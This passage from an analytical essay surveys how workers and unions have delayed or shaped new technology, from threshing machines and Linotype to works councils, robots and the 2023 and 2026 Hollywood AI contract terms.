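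Farm labourers had somewhat more success. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half their winter income, and a horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, which grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

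Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines using newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. The link was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes nearby, which suggests that labourers were less likely to riot if they could find other work.

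Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison of parishes could understate how much unrest the machines caused. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by using soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830. This method implies that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. I put little weight on the larger number because the advertisements used to count machines miss most of them. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one.

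Their paper measures how machines affected riots, not how riots affected the later use of machines. Collins's *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* is the best account of the latter. The threshing machine was standard on large grain farms in southern Scotland and northern England by 1815. Southern England adopted it more slowly, and some parishes there paid farmers to keep using the flail, the hand tool it replaced, because unemployed labourers would otherwise have needed poor relief.

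After the riots, many farmers put their machines aside to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. Adoption therefore fell in places, although Collins gives no count. The machine spread faster again after 1835, which suggests a setback of about five years. He links the recovery to rising demand for labour on farms and, from 1850, to migration from the countryside. A new poor law in 1834 may also have helped by making it cheaper for farmers to employ a man than to support his family in the workhouse.

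The riots don't explain the whole five years. Where labour was cheap and the parish had to support anyone out of work, a farmer gained little from a machine even without the threat of arson. But fear seems to have had some lasting effect. Collins reports that employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s, and that many at first threshed only their wheat by machine and still threshed their barley with flails. By the 1880s, machines threshed nearly all the corn in Britain.

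### Typesetters

In 1962, New York's newspapers still set most of their type on Linotype machines. A skilled operator typed each line, and the machine cast it in hot metal. Punched tape could already drive these machines without an operator at the keyboard, and the *Los Angeles Times* was starting to prepare the tape by computer. The New York local of the International Typographical Union went on strike on 8 December 1962 over pay and automation. The strike lasted 114 days, and the settlement limited outside tape to narrow purposes such as stock-market tables.

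The union gave up its control over the technology in 1974. It signed an eleven-year contract that let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees for about 1,800 printers. The *Times* printed its last hot-metal edition in July 1978.

The machine did come later in this case. About eleven years passed between the strike settlement and the 1974 deal, but the union probably caused only part of that delay. Computerised typesetting improved a great deal in those years, and many large American dailies without such a contract kept using hot metal into the 1970s. Under the job guarantee, former Linotype operators stayed on to paste up pages after their craft had ended.

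The resistance may also have hurt the printers. Four of the city's dailies had disappeared by 1967, including three that had merged into one. Television was also taking the papers' readers and advertisers, so the strike was only one cause. But printers at the closed newspapers got nothing from the 1974 guarantee.

London's print unions held out longer but lost more suddenly. In January 1986, Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its newspapers to a new computerised plant at Wapping, in east London, and dismissed more than 5,000 striking workers. Members of the electricians' union helped run the plant. The printers had controlled entry to the old composing rooms but could not control who worked at Wapping, much as a guild could not control an enclave outside its town.

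### Dockers and containers

On the US West Coast, dockers had won rules that limited the size of each load and required more men than the work needed. Dockers sometimes had to take cargo off a pallet and restack it on the pallet before it reached the ship. In October 1960, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union agreed to give up many of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The employers promised not to lay off registered dockers and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for guaranteed earnings and early retirement.

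The shipping line Matson began carrying containers from California to Hawaii in 1958, two years before the deal, so the union did not keep containers out or clearly delay them. The agreement made the jobs last longer. Much of the early saving came from larger loads and smaller gangs on ordinary cargo, which shows that the old rules had been costly. But those rules governed the handling of loose cargo more than the adoption of containers.

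Containers took another decade to transform world trade, mainly for other reasons. Shipping lines had to agree on standard sizes, ports had to build cranes and storage yards, and shipowners had to replace their vessels.

The delay was clearer in London, where the Transport and General Workers' Union refused to handle container ships at Tilbury's new berths from early 1968 until 1970. Meanwhile, traffic went to ports on the Continent and to Felixstowe, a small port outside the national scheme that governed dock employment. Felixstowe later became Britain's largest container port. The ban delayed containers at Tilbury by about two years, but it delayed British trade as a whole by much less.

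### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A fireman on a steam locomotive kept the fire burning and the boiler supplied with water. A diesel has no fire to tend, but in 1937 the firemen's union and the American railways agreed that all but the smallest diesels would carry a fireman. The rule did little to slow the switch to diesel. Railways bought diesels in large numbers after the Second World War, and by 1960 steam had almost vanished from American main lines.

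The rule did little to slow the switch to diesel because steam locomotives needed a fireman too. It removed one of the diesel's advantages, but diesels still saved money on fuel and repairs, and railways could couple several units together under a single crew. In terms of Comin and Hobijn's model, the rule narrowed the gap between the old technology and the new one without closing it.

The firemen's jobs lasted much longer than the work they were hired to do. In 1963, after the railways had tried for four years to remove the firemen, Congress imposed arbitration to avert a national strike. The arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate about 90% of firemen's posts on freight and yard locomotives, and roughly 18,000 jobs disappeared over the next two years. The dispute resumed when the award expired. In 1972, 35 years after the original agreement, the two sides agreed to let most of the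 remaining posts end as their holders retired or moved on.

### Musicians and recorded music

American cinemas employed thousands of musicians to accompany silent films. After sound films arrived in 1927, the American Federation of Musicians paid for newspaper advertisements urging audiences to reject "canned music". Audiences preferred the new films, and the campaign did not delay the switch to sound or prolong the musicians' jobs. Most cinemas had installed sound equipment within a few years.

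The union had more leverage over record companies, which needed its members to make new records. In August 1942 it ordered its members to stop recording. Decca settled in September 1943, and the two largest companies, Columbia and RCA Victor, held out until November 1944. During the ban, the companies released recordings they had stockpiled and made new ones with unaccompanied singers, who did not belong to the union. They agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. Congress outlawed funds run by unions alone in 1947, and the union's second recording ban, in 1948, ended with an independent trustee in charge of the money.

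The bans delayed new instrumental recordings by up to 27 months but did not delay the spread of records, whose sales reached new highs soon after the war. Radio stations and jukeboxes could keep playing existing discs. The fund kept some musicians in work who would otherwise have lost it, much like the container royalty on the East Coast docks.

Britain came closer to capping the use of recorded music. For decades, the record companies' licensing body limited the hours for which the BBC could broadcast records, and the Musicians' Union supported the limits because they preserved work for live players. The BBC could not ignore the limits because they rested on copyright, but from 1964 many listeners tuned in to pirate stations that broadcast records from ships offshore. The limits survived until a competition inquiry in 1988 recommended abolishing them.

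Foreign competition can also break up work rules. In the VoxEU article, Desmet and Parente describe American iron-ore mines whose productivity had stagnated in the 1970s and early 1980s. When Brazilian exporters threatened their market, the unions made concessions on work practices and productivity rose sharply. The unions had evidently been holding back productivity, though more by restricting who did which tasks than by opposing a particular machine.

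### Strikes that brought machines forward

Resistance can also speed up invention, as the link Presidente found between strong labour institutions and robots might suggest. *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (Bruland, 1982) examined three machines that British textile employers pursued in response to conflict with skilled workers.

The best-known example is the self-acting mule, a machine for spinning cotton. Skilled men had to operate the earlier version partly by hand, and they used this position to strike for higher pay. During a dispute in the mid-1820s, mill owners asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that would work without skilled spinners. He patented one in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. It spread slowly, and owners kept hand-operated mules for fine yarn for decades. The men who minded the new machines also formed strong unions,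 so the invention weakened the spinners less than the owners had hoped.

Calico printers, who stamped patterns on cotton cloth with wooden blocks, also had a powerful organisation. Their employers turned to machines that printed from engraved cylinders. Thomas Bell had already patented this method in 1783, but conflict with the printers gave employers a reason to extend it to patterns that had needed hand printers.

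The third case is wool combing, which straightened the fibres before spinning. Edmund Cartwright patented a combing machine around 1790, but it did not displace the hand combers. Combers in Bradford struck for about five months in 1825 and lost. Although this gave employers a strong reason to replace them, machines good enough to do so across most of the trade arrived only in the late 1840s and 1850s. The strike may have encouraged invention, but the technical problem still took another twenty years or more to solve.

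It is hard to know how much strikes hastened any of these machines. Engineers were already working on similar devices, and employers had reasons to cut labour costs even in years without strikes. Some contemporaries who told the story, such as the chemist Andrew Ure, championed the factory owners and wanted to persuade workers that unions were self-defeating. The wool-combing case is the most useful for forecasting because it shows that a strong motive to replace workers has little effect until the capability gap is large enough.

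Few of the delays in this history have firm dates, and the lengths below are approximate.

| Case | Means of resistance | Delay to the technology | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon loom, from c. 1579 | Suppression in Danzig, import bans elsewhere | About 25 years to the Dutch patent; longer in some countries | Adoption in other places |
| Cotton in Normandy, to 1782 | Guild rules | No date; production moved to enclaves | Abolition of French guilds in 1791 |
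| Threshing machines, 1830 | Riots and arson | About 5 years, partly due to cheap labour | Rising demand for farm labour |
| New York typesetters, 1962–74 | Strike and contract | Up to 11 years | Lifetime job guarantee |
| West Coast dockers, to 1960 | Work rules | None clear for containers | Payments and a no-layoff promise |
| Tilbury dockers, 1968–70 | Refusal to handle containers | About 2 years at one port | Union lifted the ban after traffic had moved |
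| Diesel firemen, 1937–72 | Staffing rule | Little or none; jobs lasted 35 years | Arbitration, then gradual attrition |
| American musicians, 1942–44 | Recording ban | Up to 27 months for new recordings | Royalty fund |
| Records on the BBC, to 1988 | Copyright licences | A ceiling that lasted for decades | Competition inquiry |

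## Do workplaces with organised workers adopt technology more slowly?

Historians write more about disputes in which workers resisted new machines than about unions that accepted them, so the famous cases probably exaggerate how much a typical union slows adoption. Studies of many workplaces avoid this problem, and most of those that measure adoption find little or no delay.

Such studies are hard to interpret because organised workplaces differ from others in many ways besides the union. In any German workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, a committee that represents them to management. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018) used a 2016 survey of German employers and found that 27% of workplaces without a council had not considered digital technologies at all,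 compared with 11% of those with one.

When Genz and colleagues controlled for size, industry and other characteristics, workplaces with councils were slightly behind in technology. Without those controls they look more advanced, but 87% of the workplaces with more than 500 employees had a council, against 20% of those with fewer than 200, and large employers tend to be ahead in technology anyway.

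### Works councils and other representatives in Europe

The remaining gap was small. When managers rated how well equipped they were with digital technologies compared with others in their sector, on a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.1 without a council and 5.8 with one. A council could cause such a gap because it can veto technology that monitors individual workers, as a lot of modern software does. Managers with a council had considered the technologies about as seriously as managers without one, so the delay, if it is real, probably arises between the decision to invest and the installation.

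Works councils seemed more welcoming of technology where the work was physically hard. Where nobody did heavy work, managers rated workplaces with councils 5.9 and those without 6.3. Where everybody did, the ratings were 5.7 and 5.6. Workers have an obvious reason to want a machine that does the lifting, but only 46 workplaces were in this last group, and the reversal was no longer statistically significant after Genz and colleagues reweighted the sample to make workplaces with and without councils more alike. All these figures are managers' opinions from a single year, and Genz and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from them.

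*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) used a firmer measure, from a later wave of the same survey that asked employers about the robots they used between 2014 and 2018. Plants with works councils were no less likely to use robots or to start using them. Among 187 plants that had recently bought their first robots, those with councils had about as many robots per worker as the others, but the share that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots are generally larger and more productive than the cheap ones that work alongside people.

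The plants with councils also gained more from their robots. Before the robots arrived, their value added per worker was about 12% higher than that of similar plants without councils, a gap that could have been due to chance. Afterwards, it was about 30% higher. The share of staff they trained during the installation was about 15 percentage points larger. Councils also made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only where the employer could easily have found replacements.

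Findeisen and colleagues explain this by the cost of displacing workers. Suppose a robot would save a firm 10 a year after all its costs, but a council makes the firm spend 20 a year on keeping and retraining the people it replaces. The firm won't buy that robot, but it will still buy one that saves 50. If this is right, councils discourage firms from buying the least useful robots, so the robots they do buy bring a larger gain on average.

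By the same logic, plants with councils should buy slightly fewer robots, but Findeisen and colleagues found no sign of that. There may be few such marginal robots, or the sample may be too small to show the difference. The comparison between plants is also only descriptive, so well-run plants might have both works councils and better robots without one causing the other.

Evidence from the rest of Europe points the same way. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union. About a quarter had a union, works council or similar body. After controls for size, industry, country and several other characteristics, workplaces with representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics. Only 7% of all workplaces used robots, so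 a 1.4-point difference is fairly large in proportion. Data analytics was used by 45%, but the survey question was vague enough to include ordinary software.

Belloc and colleagues then looked at why worker representation and robot use went together. The link was no stronger where there had been strikes, as it should have been if employers were buying robots to escape difficult workers. It was stronger where workers did unpleasant or physically demanding tasks, which fits the German pattern. It also largely disappeared once they accounted for how much influence the representatives had over training, working time and the organisation of work. This suggests that representatives help with the reorganisation a new technology requires, although employers who already cooperate with staff may be more inclined to invest.

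An Italian law gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that size should be much alike apart from this right, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of representation. In one study that used this comparison, representation raised the share of firms buying advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no statistically significant effect on robots. The results changed somewhat with the statistical method, and they concern firms with about 15 workers, few of which would buy robots in any case.

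### American unions and research

The clearest evidence of a negative effect comes from the United States, where workers usually form a union by winning an election among the employees it would represent. *Do unions affect innovation?*, by Bradley, Kim and Tian, compared firms where the union narrowly won with firms where it narrowly lost. Such narrow results are close to chance, so the two groups should be similar in other respects. Three years after the vote, the firms with a new union had 8.7% fewer patents, and citations to their patents were 12.5% lower.

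Few inventors join unions, so the effect must be mostly indirect. Bradley and colleagues found that the unionised firms cut research spending, their inventors produced less, and some of the more innovative inventors left. Unions tend to narrow pay differences, which may give highly paid staff a reason to leave. The threat of hold-up may also discourage managers from spending on research, as it can discourage them from building a plant.

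The effect was statistically insignificant in states with right-to-work laws, which forbid employers from making union membership or dues a condition of a job. Firms also moved their research away from states where unions had won, much as French cotton makers had moved to places without guilds. Bradley and colleagues mention Boeing, which in 2009 chose South Carolina, a right-to-work state, over Washington for a new Dreamliner plant. Its chief executive blamed frequent strikes.

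An earlier study by the economists John DiNardo and David Lee casts some doubt on the explanation. They also compared narrow union wins and losses, and found that unions had very little effect on wages, sales, productivity or business survival. Workers who don't win higher wages aren't taking much of the return on research, although managers might cut research because they expect wage demands. The economist Brigham Frandsen also found signs that the parties influence very close results, for example by challenging individual ballots, so these elections may be less random than they look.

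The bigger weakness for forecasting is that patents measure invention, not adoption. A firm that cuts research can still buy robots or software. Most firms that use AI buy it from a developer, so a study of what firms install is more relevant to AI than a study of what they patent.

The same problem affects the broader American literature. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), in *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, reviewed 147 studies and concluded that powerful American unions lead companies to cut research and capital investment. The review comes from the Mercatus Center and argues for loosening American labour law. Even if its conclusion is right, less investment need not mean less automation. A company that closes a plant or declines to build one invests less, but may still fill its remaining plants with machines.

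### Pay and routine jobs in Norway

Unions can affect adoption through wages even if they never object to new technology. In *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, Kostøl and Svarstad (2023) studied every Norwegian workplace between 2000 and 2014. They used changes in the tax rules for union members to estimate how the mix of occupations changes when more of the staff join. These tax changes altered the incentive to join for reasons unrelated to any particular workplace's technology.

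They found that unions raised the pay of routine workers, whose jobs machines could most easily do, relative to other workers. Employers then wanted relatively fewer routine workers, which is consistent with the reverse effect described earlier.

Unions also changed the mix of jobs by more than the change in pay would explain. Kostøl and Svarstad take this as some support for theories in which unions bargain over jobs as well as wages, so that a firm's workforce differs from the one it would choose at those wages. The study's main weakness is that it measures jobs rather than technology, so a workplace with fewer routine workers could have installed software or outsourced the work.

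### The football makers who hid a better tool

Unlike these studies, the experiment with Pakistani football makers observed workers stopping a particular machine. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017), the full account of the experiment, explains how a few employees without a union stopped it.

A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons don't fit together neatly, so some of each sheet goes to waste. Atkin and colleagues designed a die based on the tightest known arrangement of pentagons. It cut the cost of material per pentagon by nearly 7% and the total cost of a ball by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry where the average profit margin was 8%.

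In May 2012 the team gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected it to spread quickly. By August 2013 only five of those firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When they asked the others why not, the most common answer was resistance from employees.

More than 90% of firms in the town paid cutters by the piece, which gave the cutters the financial reason to resist described earlier. Many owners depended on their cutters to find out whether the die worked, and some cutters told them it didn't. The one large firm that adopted the die enthusiastically, buying 40 of them, paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

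In September 2013 Atkin and colleagues randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded both groups about the die and offered another demonstration. In the second group, they also explained the conflict over pay to each owner and offered a bonus to one cutter and one printer at each firm. The printer was included because he had to adjust his work slightly to suit the new panels. Each worker would receive about a month's earnings, $150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer, if he could show the owner that he knew how to use the die.

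Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those in the bonus group had adopted it, and none in the other group had. The bonuses cost $270 per firm, while the die saved a typical firm about $413 a month, so an owner who had paid them himself would have recovered the money in about three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either hadn't thought of changing how they paid workers or thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

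The experiment has only 26 firms in its main comparison. The owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation that the others didn't, so the bonus may not account for the whole effect. Still, the experiment is the best direct evidence that workers can block a useful tool, which they did for at least 15 months without a contract, a strike or a law.

The cutters feared for their own pay, however, rather than for their trade, since the die would, if anything, have slightly increased the demand for cutters. They could resist because they knew more about the tool than their employer did. An office manager who asks staff whether an AI tool is any good is in a similar position to the football manufacturers, and could be misled by people who expect the tool to cost them money. The experiment suggests that employers can remove this kind of resistance cheaply once they understand it.

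### Why the results differ

The studies with the strongest designs also point in different directions, so the disagreement isn't just due to mistaking correlation for cause. The study of American elections found fewer patents, the study of the Italian size rule found more digital tools, and the study of Norwegian tax changes found fewer routine jobs. Each comes fairly close to a natural experiment. Their results are compatible, since a firm could easily do less research, buy more software and employ fewer clerks at the same time.

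Each design also covers an unusual group of workplaces. A union that wins an election by a few votes starts with nearly half the staff against it, and a firm with 16 employees is unlikely to have a militant workforce. We can learn little from either about the dockworkers' union on the American East Coast, which has the support of most of its members and can close every major port on that coast.

The type of bargaining probably matters too. An American union that wins an election is the only body allowed to negotiate for the workers it covers, and its main source of leverage is the strike. German law forbids works councils to strike, and each council represents a single employer's staff, the kind of group that Dowrick and Spencer expect to resist new technology less. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin describe German and British unions as more cooperative than American ones.

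But union hostility to automation doesn't reliably lead to fewer machines. The Korea Times (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung compared union resistance to the humanoid robot Atlas with the Luddite movement, yet South Korea has the highest density of industrial robots in the world. Its large car and electronics industries would use many robots under any system of labour relations, so its robot density is weak evidence about whether unions sped up automation, but it suggests that they haven't done much to stop it.

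A further reason for the mixed results is that unions want different things. In *The Impact of Collective Bargaining on Management* (1960), the American economists Sumner Slichter, James Healy and Robert Livernash distinguished five policies that a union can take towards a new machine:

- Willing acceptance means letting the machine in without special conditions. They thought this was the most common policy. Peitchinis, in *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes*, likewise concluded from a survey of unions in the early 1980s that they generally did not oppose new technology. Unions have a reason to play down their opposition in a survey, but the European data on robots agree with them.
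- Opposition means trying to keep the machine out. The Pakistani cutters did this informally, and the refusal to handle containers at Tilbury was an organised version.
- Competition means helping the old method to survive, for example by accepting lower pay or working faster. None of the statistical studies measures this.
- Encouragement means pressing the employer to install the machine. The American miners' union did so in the 1950s, because it preferred a smaller number of well-paid jobs. German works councils may do something similar where the work is heavy.
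- Adjustment means accepting the machine and bargaining over its effects on staff. This fits the German plants that trained and kept their workers when the robots arrived, as well as the lifetime guarantee for New York's printers.

Opposition should delay adoption, encouragement should bring it forward, and adjustment should mainly change which machines a firm buys and what happens to its staff. An average across all unions mixes these policies together. If one union keeps a machine out and another asks for it, the average effect may be close to zero even though both had a large effect at their own workplace. Knowing a union's policy is therefore much more useful for forecasting adoption in its occupation than knowing that the union exists. The average is the right number for forecasting adoption across a whole economy, and these studies suggest that it is small and could be positive or negative.

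### AI in organised workplaces

Nearly all of this evidence predates generative AI, which affects office workers and professionals more than the factory workers in most of these studies. The most direct study of AI is *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues. It measures AI investment at publicly traded American companies through the staff they employed, and compares how that investment changed over several years in companies that unionised and companies that didn't.

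Unionised companies invested more cautiously in AI. The difference was greatest where employees felt less secure in their jobs and where AI could disrupt more of the company's work, which is where employees would have the most reason to resist. But AI investment raised market value more at unionised companies, particularly where employees were satisfied with their job security and took part in decisions. This resembles the German finding that plants with works councils got more out of the robots they bought.

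In an earlier version, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, Park and colleagues wrote that unionisation "constrains" AI investment. They have since dropped that wording and now describe the pattern as extra scrutiny of investment decisions rather than simple resistance. The softer wording suits the evidence better, because companies whose workers unionise may already be in trouble or have poor relations with staff, and either could hold back AI investment without any action by the union. Counting AI specialists also misses companies that buy a chatbot subscription for everyone, which is how many office workers get AI.

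German firms with works councils have taken up AI fairly quickly. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 385 such firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The share using at least one AI application in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%. Far fewer had a company agreement specifically about AI, though the number rose from 4 to 31.

About half of the works councils described a cooperative relationship with management. The other half had little involvement in planning or introducing new technology, and often had to fight for their legal rights. Some firms abandoned AI after a trial, including 40 that dropped an application in IT, but Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this largely to disappointing results.

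Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey can't show whether councils slowed AI adoption, because it includes only firms with councils. Its 62% also isn't comparable with figures for German employers in general. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, found that the share of employers using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. That is far below 62%, but it covers only generative AI and includes the smallest employers. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack left out firms with fewer than 50 employees and concentrated on industries where AI is most useful.

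American workers' own reports also give no sign that unions keep such technology out. In a 2024 survey described by Equitable Growth (2026), a US research organisation, unionised workers were 33% more likely than others to report regular automated monitoring of their work and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules or tasks. Unions are common in large, closely managed workplaces such as warehouses and hospitals, which probably explains much of the difference. Union members may also know more about the software their employer uses.

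The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project should provide better evidence. It will combine German company records with new employer surveys to find out whether works councils affect the amount and type of AI that firms adopt. The project runs until September 2028, so forecasters won't have its full results for some time.

Even if unions greatly slowed AI adoption among their members, the national rate in the United States would change little. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the workforce, or about 130 million people, has no union representation. If 60% of non-union workers used a new AI tool and unions halved that rate to 30% among their own members, 57% of all workers would use it, rather than 60%. Unions could matter far more in an occupation where most workers belong to one, or in a country where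 unions cover most of the workforce. They could also matter more if non-union employers copied the terms that unions win.

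## What have union contracts done to the use of AI since the Hollywood writers' strike?

Hollywood is a better place than most to study how organised resistance affects the use of AI, because unions cover most of the writing and acting in American studio productions. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA both went on strike in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and both renewed their contracts in 2026. Those contracts regulate credit, pay and consent when studios use AI, but ban few uses outright.

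### What the writers won in 2023

The writers' strike lasted 148 days and ended in September 2023 with a three-year agreement (DLA Piper, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that no issue resonated more during the strike than AI in script writing. But the writers also wanted better streaming pay, minimum staffing in writers' rooms and higher residuals, the payments they receive when a company reuses their work. The length of the strike is therefore a poor measure of how much they would sacrifice to limit AI.

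The guild first asked for a rule that AI could not write or rewrite writers' material. VICE reported that the studios rejected it and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The final agreement included no such ban. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the guild's guide for members, lists the terms writers got.

The main term is that AI is not a writer under the contract, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the writing that earns credit and pay. A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script must treat that writer as the first writer of the screenplay. It can't pay the lower fee for a rewrite or use the AI script to reduce the writer's credit or the rights that come with original work.

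Suppose a studio pays 100 for an original screenplay and 40 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could generate a draft with AI almost for free, hire someone to rewrite it, and save about 60. With the rule, it pays 100 either way, so the AI draft doesn't reduce the fee. The studio may still gain if the draft helps its executives explain what they want or helps the writer finish the script sooner.

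A studio must also tell a writer if any material it gives them was wholly or partly generated by AI. This makes the pay rule enforceable, since a writer who didn't know where a draft came from couldn't claim the full fee. The studio doesn't have to tell audiences.

A writer may use AI with the studio's consent and under its policies, but the studio can't require writers to use it. A screenwriter paid a flat fee who drafts faster with AI keeps the whole fee, so the contract gives such writers a personal incentive to use it. The Pakistani cutters were in the opposite position, because the savings from the new die went to the owner. Opinion among writers may discourage AI use more than the contract does. One writer told LAist, "Every writer I know loathes it", but writers who do use AI have good reason to hide it from their colleagues.

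The two sides did not settle whether AI companies may train their models on scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

### Did the writers' AI terms change in 2026?

The WGA (2026) announced that writers ratified a new contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38%). It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*.

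Press accounts of the AI terms differ. LRI Online, which advises employers on union matters, wrote that "almost nothing changed", while Broadcast reported that the contract added requirements. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI.

According to the WGA's summary, the 2026 contract keeps every AI protection from 2023 and adds a requirement that companies notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. LRI Online was therefore right about how studios may use AI to write scripts, and Broadcast was right that the contract contains something new.

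The new duty to give notice is narrower than it appears in the summary. Under the full text of the agreement (WGA, 2026), it applies only when the company receives compensation, the licence goes to an unaffiliated third party, and the work will train a system that is publicly and commercially available. A studio that trains its own private model on its scripts doesn't have to give notice under this clause. The guild can raise the subject at the meetings it may request with each company at least twice a year, but those meetings may be confidential, and the clause doesn't oblige a studio to change its plans.

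Health insurance was the priority in these negotiations. The WGA's question-and-answer page says the guild's negotiators accepted a four-year contract, instead of the usual three, to get larger contributions to the health fund. The studios had wanted five years. As a result, the 2023 rules on AI scripts will probably last until at least May 2030, however good the models get. A forecaster can treat the rules as fixed for that period, since neither side can change them without the other's agreement.

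### What the actors agreed

The actors' 2023 contract required consent and payment for digital replicas, computer-generated versions of a real performer's voice or likeness. But SAG-AFTRA told its members that a producer could refuse to hire an actor who would not agree to a replica. A star can probably say no and keep the part, but an actor competing with hundreds of others for a small role may not be able to.

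The 2026 contract, which runs until 30 June 2030, closed several gaps. A summary for agents, the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), lists the changes:

- A replica made from ordinary footage now has the same protections as one made by scanning the actor.
- A producer who uses a replica that somebody else created must pay at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals where a live performance would have earned them. Previously the two sides could agree any price.
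- Producers will need an actor's consent before they use a replica to dub a performance into another language. Until now they have not needed it, and the new rule covers only productions that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027.
- Producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike where the use would need consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The strike rule protects the union's main source of leverage. During the American musicians' recording ban of 1942–44, record companies released recordings they had stockpiled, and replicas could give film producers a similar reserve.

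The dubbing rule is less helpful to the people whom AI dubbing threatens most. It requires consent from the original actor, who may like the idea of speaking fluent Portuguese in their own voice, but gives no say to the Brazilian actor who would otherwise have dubbed the part.

The most publicised term concerns "synthetics", AI-generated performers who look like real people but don't depict anyone in particular. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, had made them a public issue. Producers agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain before using one. If they break these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

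TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* found that the contract does not define "significant additional value", but it requires the producer to show that a synthetic adds value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that synthetics and replicas differ very little in what they can do. If so, the rule should push producers towards replicas, for which they pay a real actor. That would change how films use AI without reducing how much they use.

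The threat of damages works like a tax of uncertain size. Suppose a synthetic would save a producer $40,000 and losing in arbitration would cost $100,000. The producer gains on average only if the chance of losing is below 40%. The union had been expected to ask for a more predictable charge, nicknamed the "Tilly tax", under which a producer would pay a union fund as much as a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

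The definition of a synthetic excludes any character voiced by a person, so a producer could apparently avoid the rule by pairing a generated face with a hired voice actor. It also excludes generated characters that don't clearly seem to be human performers.

More than 90% of votes cast favoured the contract, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. Union leaders expect the terms to keep AI actors rare. It's too early to test this, because the contract took effect only in July and the studios had no established practice of using AI actors before then. If few appear in the next year or two, the contract could be the reason, but so could audiences' dislike of them or the quality of the technology.

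Directors also got new AI terms in 2026. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an article by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, reports that the terms reinforce directors' authority over AI-generated footage and create an employer-funded programme to train directors in the technology. This training should make adoption easier.

### What studios have done with AI

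Studios have used AI heavily since the strikes, mostly in work that the writers' and actors' AI clauses regulate least. Netflix said in July 2026 that productions had used generative AI in about 300 of its titles that year (Gerut 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). Most of this use was in post-production, which includes editing and visual effects. Teams used AI to enhance crowd scenes, opening shots and historical battles.

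One documentary series, *The American Experiment*, contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage that Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said took half the time and half the money. He also said some productions would have had to cut back important shots they couldn't afford without AI. In those cases AI added footage without replacing anyone, though Netflix has an interest in describing it that way. Netflix reportedly paid up to $600 million in March 2026 for InterPositive, a film technology company owned by the actor Ben Affleck, so it evidently expects to use much more AI.

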